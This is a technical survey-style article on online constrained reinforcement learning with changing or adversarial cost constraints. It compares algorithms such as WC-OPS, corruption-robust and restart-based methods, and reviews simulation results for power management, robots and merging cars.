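To set Γ, the agent adds up all the costs it has observed along its paths, with negative costs offsetting positive ones. It then subtracts a threshold C_t that covers what noise and learning errors could explain:

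C_t = 21L|X|√(2t|A| ln(2mT²|X||A|/δ)).

Γ is the result, limited to the range from 0 to C_t, and each constraint has its own Γ. As long as the observed violation stays below the threshold, the agent uses plain means.

In the published formula, 1 + Γ can exceed N for a pair with few visits, which makes β greater than 1 and gives some older costs negative weights. The proof treats the estimate as an ordinary weighted average, so an implementation should cap β at 1.

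#### The decision set

The agent turns these estimates into a set of policies that it may play. The set contains every occupancy measure q that the plausible transitions allow and that satisfies

(ĝ − b)·q ≤ 0 for every constraint.

Here b is the confidence width √(2 ln(2m|X||A|T/δ)/N), which makes the cost estimates optimistic. After each episode, the agent recomputes this set and moves its policy a small step within it, towards actions with lower estimated loss. The algorithm never uses ρ because it has no multiplier to keep bounded. However, as in PDGD-OPS, the agent has to solve a convex optimisation problem in every episode.

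#### An example of a changing cost

Suppose the fast action has a cost of 0 for the first 50 million of 100 million episodes and +1 after that, while the slow action always has a cost of −0.5. The agent plays fast as often as its estimates allow, so at first it plays fast nearly all the time.

With plain means, the estimated cost of fast rises very slowly after the change because the average still includes 50 million old observations. The agent therefore plays fast too often until the end of the run, and its cumulative violation reaches about 26 million.

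WC-OPS behaves the same way for the first 2.2 million episodes after the change. The observed violation then passes the threshold, which for δ = 0.001 is about 2 million by that point. Γ becomes positive, and the estimated cost of the fast action rises from 0.04 to more than 0.8 over the next 30,000 episodes. The agent soon plays fast only about a third of the time, which is safe at the new cost. Its cumulative violation levels off just above 2 million, less than a tenth of the total with plain means.

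### Why WC-OPS works in both cases

Under stochastic constraints, Γ stays at 0 with high probability. Stradi and colleagues prove this by induction over episodes. If the agent has used plain means so far, its confidence intervals hold and the observed violation in the next episode will still be below the threshold, so the agent keeps using plain means. The best safe policy is always in the decision set, so regret is Õ(√T). The agent's policy exceeds the limit in each episode by no more than the confidence widths and transition errors allow, so the positive violation is also Õ(√T).

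This result does not require a positive margin. In the fast/slow example with a million episodes and δ = 0.001, the bound on positive violation is about 169,000, or 0.17 per episode.

Under adversarial constraints, the confidence intervals carry no statistical guarantee, and the violation bound comes from how the estimates change. The agent's policy always satisfies the estimated constraint, so apart from the confidence widths and transition errors, it can violate the real one only if the new costs are higher than the estimates. Each visit moves the estimate toward the new cost by β times the difference between them. Because the estimate stays between −1 and 1, its net rise is at most 2, so with a constant β the differences for one action add up to at most 2/β.

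For a plain mean, 2/β is 2N, which is too large to be a useful bound. But once the violation reaches about twice the threshold, Γ is at its maximum, which is of order √T. The sum is then at most of order N/√T, which is no more than √T. From that point, the violation can rise to at most about three times the threshold.

The resulting bound of Õ(√T) on cumulative violation has no factor of 1/ρ. In the fast/slow example, the bound averages less than one unit per episode after about half a million episodes, compared with about 14 billion for PDGD-OPS. Both figures come from upper bounds with loose constants, so they do not show how much better WC-OPS would do in practice.

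Stradi and colleagues say this guarantee holds without Slater's condition. It still requires that the decision set never becomes empty, which is ensured if some policy takes only actions whose cost is at most 0 in every episode. If every action had a cost of +1 in every episode, no algorithm could keep its violation sublinear.

The threshold also limits how soon the agent can react. In a million-episode run of the fast/slow example, the threshold reaches about 252,000 by the end, so the weights would change then only if the violation averaged more than 0.25 per episode over the whole run. With 100 states (counting each step's copies separately), ten actions and ten steps, even an agent incurring the maximum cost at every step would stay below the threshold for about five billion episodes. A shorter simulation with these constants would test only plain means.

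#### A stricter margin and a stronger benchmark

The agent also has to earn a share of the reward under adversarial constraints, so the decision set must always contain a good enough policy. WC-OPS needs its stricter margin for this condition. The margin measures slack at the policy's worst single action in any episode.

The agent estimates the costs of different state-action pairs from different episodes, which can make a safe policy look unsafe. Consider a two-step policy whose costs are −1 and then +0.8 in odd episodes, and +0.8 and then −1 in even ones. Its total is −0.2 in every episode, so it is always safe. But if the agent visited the first pair only in even episodes and the second only in odd ones, it would estimate both costs at +0.8 and the total at +1.6. Once the confidence widths were small, the decision set would exclude this policy. This cannot happen if each of the policy's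 actions has a slack of at least ρ in every episode, because any weighted average of an action's costs then has at least that slack too.

With this definition, ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent earns at least a fraction

α = ρ/(1 + ρ)

of the benchmark's reward, minus a term of order √T that does not depend on ρ. If a policy has a slack of 0.05 at each of ten steps, α is 1/21. A per-episode margin of 0.5 gives PDGD-OPS the same fraction, since 0.5/(10 + 0.5) is also 1/21. If the slack is uneven, the stricter margin is smaller and may be zero, in which case WC-OPS guarantees no reward at all.

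In return, the benchmark is the policy with the highest reward when there is no constraint. In the usual fast/slow example, that policy earns 1 per episode instead of 0.6, so a third of the benchmark's reward is 0.33 instead of 0.2. But this improvement does not depend on the new weights, because the mixture argument would give the primal-dual methods the same stronger benchmark.

The table compares the three algorithms. Its rates omit logarithms and all factors except T, L and ρ. "Enough margin" means that ρ meets the algorithm's own condition.

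| | PDGD-OPS | PDB-PS | WC-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | Full | Bandit | Bandit |
| **Policy update** | Convex optimisation | A formula in each state | Convex optimisation |
| **Regret and cumulative violation, stochastic constraints** | L²√T/ρ² with enough margin, otherwise T^(3/4) | L²√T/ρ² with enough margin, otherwise T^(3/4) | L√T, no margin needed |
| **Positive violation, stochastic constraints** | No bound | No bound | L√T |
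| **Cumulative violation, adversarial constraints** | L²√T/ρ² with enough margin | L²√T/ρ² with enough margin | L√T, no positive margin needed |
| **Share of reward, adversarial constraints** | ρ/(L + ρ) with enough margin | ρ/(L + ρ) with enough margin | ρ/(1 + ρ) |
| **Benchmark for that share** | Best policy that is safe on average | Best policy that is safe on average | Best policy without constraints |
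| **Where ρ measures slack, adversarial constraints** | Total cost in the worst episode | Total cost in the worst episode | Worst single action in any episode |

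## What can be guaranteed when constraints change only a little, or only sometimes?

A guarantee for adversarial constraints has to hold even if the costs change completely in every episode, but many real changes are milder. Fog may make a road more dangerous on three days of the year, or a regulator may tighten a limit once. WC-OPS and the other best-of-both-worlds algorithms have no separate guarantee for such cases. Their theorems guarantee only a fraction of the benchmark's reward whenever the costs are not independent draws from one distribution. Other researchers measure how much the costs change and prove bounds that worsen gradually as the change grows.

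### Two measures of change

Corruption, C, compares every episode with one fixed reference. If E[g_t] is the mean cost function in episode t, then with one constraint

C = min over g of Σ_t Σ_{x,a} |E[g_t(x,a)] − g(x,a)|.

The reference g is the cost function that minimizes the sum, and the agent does not know g. The variation budget, B, is based on how much the mean cost of each state-action pair changes from one episode to the next. B takes the largest such change at each step and adds these up over all steps and episodes. Noise around a fixed mean adds nothing to either measure.

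The table shows both for 10,000 episodes in which the mean cost of a single action changes and everything else stays the same.

| Cost of the action | Variation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from −0.5 to +0.5 halfway and stays there | 1 | 5,000 |
| Rises steadily from −0.5 to +0.5 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Is −0.5, with ten separate one-episode spikes to +0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Alternates between −0.5 and +0.5 | 9,999 | 5,000 |

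A single lasting switch halfway through the run has a variation of 1 however long the run is, but its corruption is 0.5T because no single reference is close to both halves. Small variation therefore does not imply small corruption. A few brief spikes keep both measures small. Small corruption does imply small variation, because the change between two neighbouring episodes is at most the sum of their distances from the reference, so the variation B is at most twice the corruption C.

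Corruption also adds up over all state-action pairs. If fog raises the cost of 1,000 pairs by 0.1 for one episode, C rises by up to 100. With ten steps per episode, B rises by 1 when the fog arrives and by 1 when it lifts, for a total of only 2.

### Costs that are nearly always normal

In *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (NeurIPS 2025), Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues prove bounds of Õ(√T + C) on both regret and positive violation, with bandit feedback. Regret is measured against the full reward of the average-feasible benchmark, rather than a fraction of it. An earlier version, *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024), has the same bounds. In that version, C is the larger of the corruption of the costs and the corruption of the rewards, and the transitions stay fixed.

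#### Wider confidence intervals

Suppose first that the agent knows C. The algorithm for this case, NS-SOPS (non-stationary safe optimistic policy search), solves an optimistic linear program in every episode, as Efroni and colleagues do for stochastic constraints. The only new element is the confidence width. For costs between 0 and 1 and a state-action pair with N visits, it is

√(ln(2mT|X||A|/δ)/(2N)) + C/N + C/T,

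capped at 1. The first term covers noise. The second covers the possibility that all the corruption fell on episodes in which the agent visited this pair, which would shift its average by at most C/N. The third covers the difference between the reference and the average cost over the whole run, on which the benchmark depends.

In a problem with two actions, 10,000 episodes, C = 50 and δ = 0.05, the noise term falls from 0.082 after 1,000 visits to an action to 0.037 after 5,000, while the corruption terms fall from 0.055 to 0.015. The corruption terms shrink faster because a fixed amount of bad data has less effect on an average as more data comes in. The sum of C/N over N = 1, …, T is about C ln T, so the total violation is of order √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

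When C is large, the widened intervals are uninformative. In world A of the impossibility proof, the cost of *risky* drops from 1 to 0 halfway through the run, so C = T/2. The two corruption terms then add up to at least 1 after any number of visits, so the agent can never rule *risky* out.

#### When the agent does not know C

If the guess for C is too high, the agent tolerates more violation than it needs to. If the guess is too low, a few unusual episodes can make a good policy look unsafe, and under bandit feedback the agent may then stop collecting the observations that would correct the mistake.

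Stradi and colleagues therefore run about log₂ T copies of NS-SOPS, with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A run of a million episodes needs 20 copies. In each episode, a master algorithm picks one copy at random, plays its policy and passes the feedback to that copy alone. It then uses a score to raise or lower that copy's chance of being picked.

Scoring copies by reward alone would favor those with high guesses, which treat unsafe policies as possibly safe and collect more reward by playing them. The master therefore subtracts (Lm + 1)/ρ from a copy's score for each unit of estimated positive violation. With one constraint, this penalty equals the larger of the two penalties in the primal-dual method for stochastic constraints. To set it, the designer needs a lower bound on the Slater margin ρ, here measured at the average costs.

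Copies that the master rarely picks learn slowly, which could hide that one of them has the right guess. The master compensates with a bonus that grows when a copy's chance of being picked falls to a new low.

The resulting bounds still grow as √T + C, but with large factors. With one constraint, ten steps per episode, 100 states and ten actions, they multiply C by 10,000, even without the logarithms. The agent can exceed its limit by at most 10 per episode, or ten million over a million episodes, so the violation bound is uninformative once C reaches 1,000. A single episode can produce that much corruption if the costs of all 1,000 state-action pairs change by 1.

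#### Why the bound has to grow with C

The two-world example shows that the linear growth in C cannot be improved, though the factors may be. Suppose the two worlds take up only the first 2n of T episodes, and every reward and cost is 0 afterwards. With costs between −1 and 1, C is then 2n in both worlds. By the earlier argument, the lower bounds on regret in world A and violation in world B sum to n, so at least one of them is C/4 or more. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than C whenever C is much larger than √T.

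### Counting only changes in the constraints

Because C includes reward corruption, it can be large even when the constraints never change. For example, if an advertising program's click rates change every day while the rules on spending stay fixed, C is of order T and the bound guarantees nothing. Other algorithms, however, achieve √T for adversarial rewards with stochastic constraints.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* removes this weakness for multi-armed bandits, which are CMDPs with one state and one step. Rewards may change arbitrarily, and C measures only the corruption of the constraints. The paper's algorithms do not require knowledge of C, and they use a single learner instead of the collection of copies.

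#### Full feedback on the constraints

The learner estimates each action's cost by a plain average and subtracts a confidence width that covers only noise. It then chooses from the strategies that look safe under these estimates. Because the width ignores corruption, this set may exclude the benchmark x*. With high probability, though, the estimated cost of x* is at most 2C/t after t rounds, while the safest strategy has an estimated cost of at most −ρ. A mixture that gives x* the weight

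α_t = ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

is therefore in the set. With C = 50 and ρ = 0.5, this weight is 1/3 after 100 rounds and 98% after 10,000. The mixture's shortfall from x* is at most 2C/(ρt) per round, which adds up to about (2C/ρ) ln T.

The learner now has to compete with a mixture that changes over time. In the proof, the mixture changes only when t doubles, about 20 times in a million rounds. The mixture stays in the set between updates because the permitted weight on x* only rises. To follow these changes, the learner mixes a 1/T share of the uniform strategy into its own every round, as PDB-PS does.

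For a fixed margin ρ, regret and positive violation are both Õ(√T + C), where T is the number of rounds and C is the amount of corruption. With two actions, a million rounds, C = 50, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the stated bounds are about 0.32 per round for regret and 0.07 per round for violation, and corruption accounts for only about 1% of each. The rates stay the same if the learner sees only the reward of its chosen action but still sees the cost of every action.

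#### Bandit feedback on the constraints

If the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, the corruption in an action's estimate shrinks as the learner plays that action more times. Under adversarial rewards, it may have little reason to play the actions in x* early on, so a few bad observations can keep x* out of the set for a long time.

The algorithm for this case first plays every action about T^β times, for a β that the designer chooses. Afterwards it optimises over the strategies that look safe. It also requires one single action to be strictly safe in every round. For fixed numbers of actions and a fixed margin, the bounds are

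regret of order √T + T^β + C T^(1−β), and positive violation of order √T + T^β + C.

With β = 1/2, regret is of order √T + C√T, so it is sublinear only if C grows more slowly than √T. A longer exploration phase reduces the effect of corruption on regret but increases constraint violation. For a million rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two choices compare as follows.

| Exploration | Regret | Positive violation |
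|---|---|---|
| β = 1/2 | 102,000 | 2,100 |
| β = 3/4 | 36,000 | 33,000 |

The paper conjectures that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. It proposes that two problems exist, with C of order √T, such that any algorithm that keeps positive violation at √T in one must have regret well above √T in the other. A proof would have to combine noise with adversarial changes, but the usual lower-bound techniques handle only one or the other.

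The corresponding questions are open for CMDPs with several states. The paper notes that unknown constraints work in essentially the same way in bandits and CMDPs, but its theorems cover only bandits. The exploration phase is one obstacle to extending them. A bandit learner can play any action any number of times, but an agent in a CMDP must first find a policy that reaches the right state, and some states may be hard to reach under any policy.

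### A benchmark that changes with the costs

None of these bounds helps after a lasting switch, because C is then proportional to T. A method based on variation can still achieve sublinear regret and violation despite such a switch. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, whose two-world example has only one switch, because the two results use different benchmarks.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) compares the agent in each episode with the best policy that satisfies that episode's constraint, so the benchmark can change whenever the problem does. The agent's shortfall from this benchmark is called its dynamic regret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, also uses the term for problems without constraints.

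In the two-world example, risky earns 1 per episode but breaks the limit during the first half of world A and throughout world B. The benchmarks earn the following totals.

| Benchmark | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy that is safe on average | T | 0 |
| Best fixed policy that is safe in every episode | 0 | 0 |
| Best safe policy for each episode | T/2 | 0 |

A learner can come close to the last row in both worlds. It plays safe through the first half, tries risky occasionally, and switches to risky once that action adds little to the constraint total. It never has to decide how much to violate the constraint in the first half, because the moving benchmark plays safe there in both worlds. The average-feasible benchmark earns another T/2 in world A only by violating the constraint early, which no learner can safely copy.

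The moving benchmark is sometimes stronger than the average-feasible benchmark. Suppose two actions have zero constraint cost throughout a run of T rounds. One earns 1 per round in the first half only, and the other earns 1 per round in the second half only. The moving benchmark then earns T, while every fixed policy earns T/2. So neither low dynamic regret nor low regret against the average-feasible benchmark implies the other.

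The moving benchmark is attractive for safety because its policy can change with the constraints. A fleet operator can compare the cars with one policy that is safe in winter and another that is safe in summer.

### Restarts and sliding windows

An agent can follow lasting changes by forgetting old data. With restarts, it discards its estimates every W episodes and starts again. With a sliding window, it uses only the latest W episodes. In both methods, a larger W reduces noise but keeps more old data, which may describe costs that no longer apply.

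A rough calculation gives the best W. Learning from scratch costs about √W in regret or violation per block, which adds up to T/√W over T/W blocks. Changes within a block can make the agent's estimates wrong by up to the variation in that block, for up to W episodes. Over all blocks this adds BW. The two terms are equal when

W = (T/B)^(2/3), and each is then B^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For a million episodes and B = 1, W is 10,000 and each term is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. For B = 100, W falls to about 460 and each term rises to about 46,000.

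Ding and Lavaei use such restarts in a primal-dual method. The agent resets its policy to the uniform one at regular intervals and evaluates policies using only data collected since it last restarted its estimates. The method allows rewards, costs and transitions to change, so it also covers changes such as black ice. B is then the total change in all three. The analysis assumes that the designer knows B, or an upper bound on it, and a similar measure of how much the best policy changes.

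The designer also needs to know one of two things. The first is a margin by which at least one policy satisfies the constraints in each episode. The policy can differ between episodes, so this condition is weaker than the usual Slater margin under adversarial constraints. The margin limits how large the multiplier has to be. The second is a bound on how much the constraints change within each block, which a demand forecast might provide for an energy system. With this bound, no margin is necessary, but the agent has to shrink its multiplier slightly in every episode to keep it stable.

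*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that needs less memory than methods that estimate the transitions. It estimates the value of each action directly, so its tables grow with the number of states rather than its square. It also tightens the constraint by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/5). Over a long enough run, the slack from this tightening exceeds the total learning error, so the cumulative violation is zero.

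The next table gives the rates for problems with finitely many states and actions, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on problem size. B includes changes in the best policy for methods that require those changes to be known.

| Method | Knows the total change? | Dynamic regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | Yes | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
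| Ding and Lavaei, known change in each block | Yes | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) to B^(1/3) T^(3/4) | B^(1/3) T^(5/6) to B^(1/3) T^(3/4) |
| Wei and colleagues, restarts | Yes | B^(1/3) T^(4/5) | Zero for large T |
| Wei and colleagues, double restarts | No | B^(1/3) T^(8/9) | Zero for large T |

"Zero" here refers to the signed sum, so the agent may break its limit early and make up for it later. The condition on T is also extreme, requiring more than 10^38 episodes for a problem with one state, two actions, one step, a margin of 0.5 and B = 1. Wei and colleagues report much better behaviour in a simulated grid world, where their agent quickly learned to satisfy a changing constraint. Two other methods failed to do so, but one ignored constraints and the other assumed that the problem never changed. The comparison therefore shows the value of handling both constraints and change, but provides little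 evidence about the theorem's constants.

#### When nobody knows how much will change

In the double-restart method, an outer learner repeatedly chooses a guess for B and runs the restarting agent with it for T^(5/9) episodes. A run of a million episodes has about 460 trials of about 2,150 episodes each.

The outer learner needs a score for each trial. Wei and colleagues give every trial a small credit for how well it did on the constraint, and count its reward only if it met the limit. Without the credit, small and large violations would score the same. The outer learner's experiments raise the regret rate from T^(4/5) to T^(8/9).

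If the costs switched once in a million episodes, an agent that restarted exactly at the switch would need only two blocks, and its learning errors would add up to about 1,400 instead of 10,000. Ding and Lavaei suggest detecting changes to remove the need to know B, as researchers had already done for problems without constraints.

*Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) presents a primal-dual method for constrained bandits that doesn't use windows. The paper argues that because a designer has to fix the window length in advance, methods that forget old data do badly when changes are irregular or their rate is unknown. Like PDB-PS, the method keeps a minimum probability on every action.

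The regret bound depends on the path length P, the total round-to-round change in the moving benchmark's action probabilities. If the designer knows P, regret over T rounds is of order √(PT) and cumulative violation is of order √T. In world A, the benchmark moves once, from safe to risky, so P = 2. For a million rounds, √(PT) is about 1,400, the same as for a perfectly timed restart.

Si Salem also states a bound of V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V counts only changes in the rewards. This bound cannot hold for every sequence of constraints. Suppose the safe action always has reward 0 and cost −0.1, while the risky action always has reward 1 and a cost of 0 or +1 with equal probability. The rewards never change, so V = 0. The moving benchmark is chosen with each round's cost known, and it averages a reward of about 0.55 per round. A learner that cannot predict the cost can play the risky action at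 most a sixth of the time without its violation growing in proportion to T, so it earns about 0.38 less per round than the benchmark. The example does not contradict the bound in terms of P, because the benchmark's probabilities change about every other round and P is therefore of order T.

### Staying safe while the costs drift

Even with a small variation budget, a learner can still violate a constraint at the moment it changes. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid violations in every round if each decision's constraint value changes by at most δ between consecutive rounds.

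The simplest version of their method tightens the last round's constraint by δ and plays the best decision that satisfies it. The safety proof takes one line:

g_t(x) ≤ g_{t−1}(x) + δ ≤ 0.

In the fast/slow problem with δ = 0.01, this protection would make the learner play fast 49% of the time instead of 50%, which would lower its reward by 0.008 per round. A more practical version adjusts a penalty weight on cost instead of solving a constrained problem each round.

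The learner needs full feedback and a safe decision for the first round, and each later round must have some decision with a fixed amount of slack. For strongly convex losses, dynamic regret is of order √((V + δT)T), where V is the total change in the losses. This is sublinear only if V grows more slowly than T and δ shrinks as the horizon grows. The results concern convex optimisation without states, so they would apply directly to a CMDP only if the agent knew the transitions.

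The order in which the costs change now matters as well as the total change. A cost that rises steadily from −0.5 to +0.5 over 10,000 rounds has a variation of 1, and the learner can stay safe by tightening its constraint by a δ of about 0.0001. If the same rise happens in a single round, δ has to be 1. No policy in the fast/slow problem leaves a slack of more than 0.5, so none could satisfy the tightened constraint.

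## What happens in practice when constraints change against the agent?

Suppose the fast/slow agent plays 10,000 episodes and fast becomes dangerous halfway through. Fast always has a reward of 1, but its cost is −0.5 for the first 5,000 episodes and +0.5 afterwards. Slow always has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −0.5. The agent sees both costs exactly after every episode but gets no warning of the change.

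### Two agents and one sudden change

The multiplier agent always plays the action with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Its step size is 0.01, which is 1/√T for this run. In the first half, both actions keep cost below the limit, so λ stays at 0 and the agent plays fast. After the change, every fast episode raises λ by 0.005. Slow becomes as good as fast when λ reaches 0.8, so the agent takes 160 episodes to switch and accumulates a violation of 80 in that time. It then alternates between slow and fast, as primal-dual agents tend to do.

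The averaging agent estimates the cost of "fast" as the plain average of all the costs it has seen. That average is −0.5 at the halfway point and returns to 0 only in the last episode, so the agent never switches and exceeds its limit for 5,000 episodes in a row.

| Agent | Reward | Regret | Cumulative violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Multiplier, alternating after the switch | 8,064 | 1,936 | −2,420 | 1,290 |
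| Multiplier, equal mix after the switch | 8,064 | 1,936 | −2,420 | 80 |

The averaging agent scores 0 on both of the usual measures, regret and cumulative violation. Playing fast throughout has an average cost of exactly 0 over the run, so the average-feasible benchmark does the same. The 5,000 unsafe episodes show up only in positive violation.

The averaging agent takes as long to react as the preceding safe period lasted. After a million safe episodes, it would need a million unsafe ones. The multiplier agent reacts after 160 episodes however long the safe period lasted, because safe episodes cannot push λ below 0. Without that floor, λ would be −25 at the halfway point and would take 5,000 episodes just to return to 0.

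WC-OPS, the best-of-both-worlds algorithm that averages costs normally until its signed violation passes a threshold, would do no better here than the averaging agent, because its signed violation never rises above 0 in this run. This does not contradict its theorem, which bounds only the signed sum when constraints are adversarial. Averaging over only the last 500 episodes would cut the positive violation from 2,500 to about 173.

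The multiplier agent already reacts with a delay, and late cost information lengthens it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the multiplier stays at zero until the estimated cost exceeds the limit, so it can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late. If human reviewers reported each cost 100 episodes late, the multiplier agent would need 260 episodes to switch and accumulate a violation of 130.

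The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the multiplier to integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding a term for the current error and one for its trend. This combination, known as PID control, is engineers' standard remedy for slow or oscillating controllers. If the multiplier in the example also included the latest episode's violation, the agent would switch after 60 episodes instead of 160. It would still alternate afterwards if it always played its best response.

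### Harms that later savings cannot offset

Whether the averaging agent's behavior is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. The slack of 2,500 from the first half offsets the excess cost in the second half if the cost is money, but not if it is the risk of hitting a pedestrian.

The same problem arises within a single episode. To prevent isolated unsafe actions, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action. In the simplest version, the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 2 and ten steps, the first action may incur a cost of at most 0.2. But if the first nine actions incur no cost, the tenth may incur a cost of 2, so the rule limits risk early in the episode but still lets the agent save its whole budget for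 the last action.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that for accidents and expensive damage, the designer should allow only non-negative costs and set the limit to zero. An expected cost of zero then means that harm almost surely never happens. On this view, a positive limit sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk, and designers often choose it based on how much violation the agent needs in order to learn.

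A cost limit of zero is a reasonable way to state the goal, but if costs cannot be negative, no policy can stay below the limit, so the Slater margin ρ is 0. The guaranteed fraction of reward under adversarial constraints, ρ/(L + ρ), is then also 0, and the usual bound on the multiplier no longer exists. Designers who want a zero limit can use only the results that need no margin, such as the optimistic linear program for stochastic constraints.

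### Early tests on a computer processor

Mannor and colleagues followed their impossibility theorem with a test on recorded data. A controller had to decide when to put a computer's processor to sleep. Windows wakes the processor every 16 milliseconds, and in each interval the controller chose one of 11 times to switch it off, from immediately to not at all. It earned reward for the share of the interval that the processor slept. If the user or a device needed the processor while it was asleep, the controller incurred a cost of 1 for the delay. The average cost had to stay at or below 0.3.

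The cost depends on both the controller's choice and the user's behaviour, as the impossibility theorem requires. The data came from MobileMark 2005, a benchmark that simulates an ordinary Windows user, and covered 90 minutes with more than 500,000 interrupts.

Mannor and colleagues compared two heuristics without guarantees:

- **Weighted predictor:** it puts a price on cost, which it doubles whenever the average cost so far exceeds the limit and halves otherwise.
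- **Tracking forecaster:** it predicts the next interrupt, giving more weight to recent ones, and plays the best safe response. When the average cost so far is over the limit, it minimises the predicted cost instead.

The tracking forecaster earned more reward than the weighted predictor at the same average cost. Like the averaging agent, the weighted predictor would keep its penalty on costs low after a long safe period, even well after the costs had risen. This may explain part of the difference, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

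*Online Learning with Expert Advice and Finite-Horizon Constraints*, a 2008 companion study by Kveton, Yu and colleagues, limited the average delay in each ten-second period separately, so low delay in one period could not offset high delay in another. Such limits are better suited to harms that cannot be offset. The learner chose among six power-saving policies and could switch only between periods. Each policy stopped saving power whenever it was about to exceed the limit, which kept it within the limit because a processor that stays on causes no delay.

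The learner met every limit. Averaged over ten simulations, the share of time its processor slept was within two percentage points of the share under the best of the six policies. On a second recording, which covered 30 minutes of heavy use, the processor slept more than six times as much as it did under any fixed timeout that met the same limit. When Kveton and colleagues let the limits overlap, with a new ten-second period starting every second, switching between policies caused some violations. Committing to one policy for longer reduced the violations but increased regret.

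These results do not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the learner competed only with policies that met the limit in every period and always had an action known to be safe. Kveton and colleagues also say that the problem was not adversarial in the usual sense. In both studies the recording was fixed, so a user annoyed by delays could not respond by working differently.

### Simulations with adversarial constraints

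Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS in small artificial CMDPs, with about ten runs per experiment. Most tests used stochastic constraints, because strong competing algorithms exist for that setting. WC-OPS had about the same regret as the optimistic linear program of Efroni and colleagues and less than their primal-dual method. Its constraint violation was clearly lower than that of both methods in one experiment and similar in another. When rewards were adversarial and constraints stochastic, WC-OPS had lower regret than the linear program and a similar violation.

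For adversarial constraints, a gradient method adjusted the rewards and costs in response to the policy the agent had just played. The only baseline for WC-OPS was a greedy method that uses plain averages without confidence widths. WC-OPS had much lower α-regret (the shortfall from a fraction of the benchmark's reward) but about the same constraint violation.

The similar violation is not surprising, because WC-OPS uses plain averages until its violation passes the threshold. With the failure probability of 0.01 that Stradi and colleagues used, reaching that threshold takes about 49,000 episodes at the maximum cost, even in a problem with one state and two actions. Unless the runs were very long or the constants smaller than published, the tests did not run the part of the algorithm designed for adversarial constraints. The lower α-regret more likely comes from WC-OPS updating its policy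 in small steps.

As of October 2026, no constrained learner appears to have been tested at large scale against adversarial constraints. The closest evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of states and actions. Its experiments change the environment in a planned way, and its algorithms lack the guarantees described so far.

### Robots that change while the rule stays the same

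Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, changed simulated robots' bodies or tasks while they were learning. A two-legged running robot earned reward for speed and incurred a cost whenever it exceeded about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it lost a leg or got one back. In another experiment, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, switching tasks every two million steps. The safety rule in each experiment stayed the same, and the set-up assumes that the agent knows when each change happens.

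The table shows averages over five runs per method. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Constrained policy optimization restricts each policy update to keep the policy within the limit.

| Method | Cost, running robot | Cost, robot arm | Tasks completed, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 112,210 | 89% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 496 | 68,818 | 85% |
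| PPO with a multiplier | 831 | 55,758 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 577 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC (fixed price on cost) | 393 | 25,014 | 14% |

Violations rose at the start of each new task under every method, even though the rule stayed the same. Constrained policy optimization had a burst of violations when the button task was introduced and another when the task returned later, apparently because it had lost the safe behavior while training on something else. The theory in earlier sections does not cover this, because losing a leg changes the transition probabilities, which most of the theorems assume are fixed.

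Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and resists changes to the network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In the fast/slow simulation, the same fixed penalty would make an agent that relies on the latest costs switch to slow after a single unsafe episode. It would then play slow for the rest of the run and earn 0.2 per episode, while a safe mix of fast and slow would earn 0.6. The robot arm's 14% success rate looks like the same trade-off between reward and safety. The arm results are imprecise, however, because costs varied between runs and tasks by about as much as their average, or more.

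### Rules that change with the conditions

Other experiments adjust the rule itself. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) simulated a car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise changed. The method forecasts these conditions and adjusts the required gaps and closing speeds in advance. It also tightens these requirements when it predicts that conditions will change faster than the agent has been able to adapt in the past.

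| Safety rules | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 178 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119 |
| Forecast-based | 1.55 | 110 |

Fixed rules prevented 97% of the violations. Forecasting prevented about two-thirds of the rest and lowered reward by another 8%. But the method reads the current conditions directly from the simulator, which no real car can do. An adversary would also choose the changes that the method handles worst, and Tomashevskiy warns that the rules may be wrong when conditions change abruptly or in ways not covered by the forecaster's data.

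*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied how often conditions changed in the same driving task. The collision rate of PPO without constraints rose from 5.4% under constant conditions to 16.6% at the highest rate of change. With forecast-based constraints, the collision rate stayed close to zero throughout. Because the comparison is with agents that ignore safety, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from forecasting rather than from having constraints at all.

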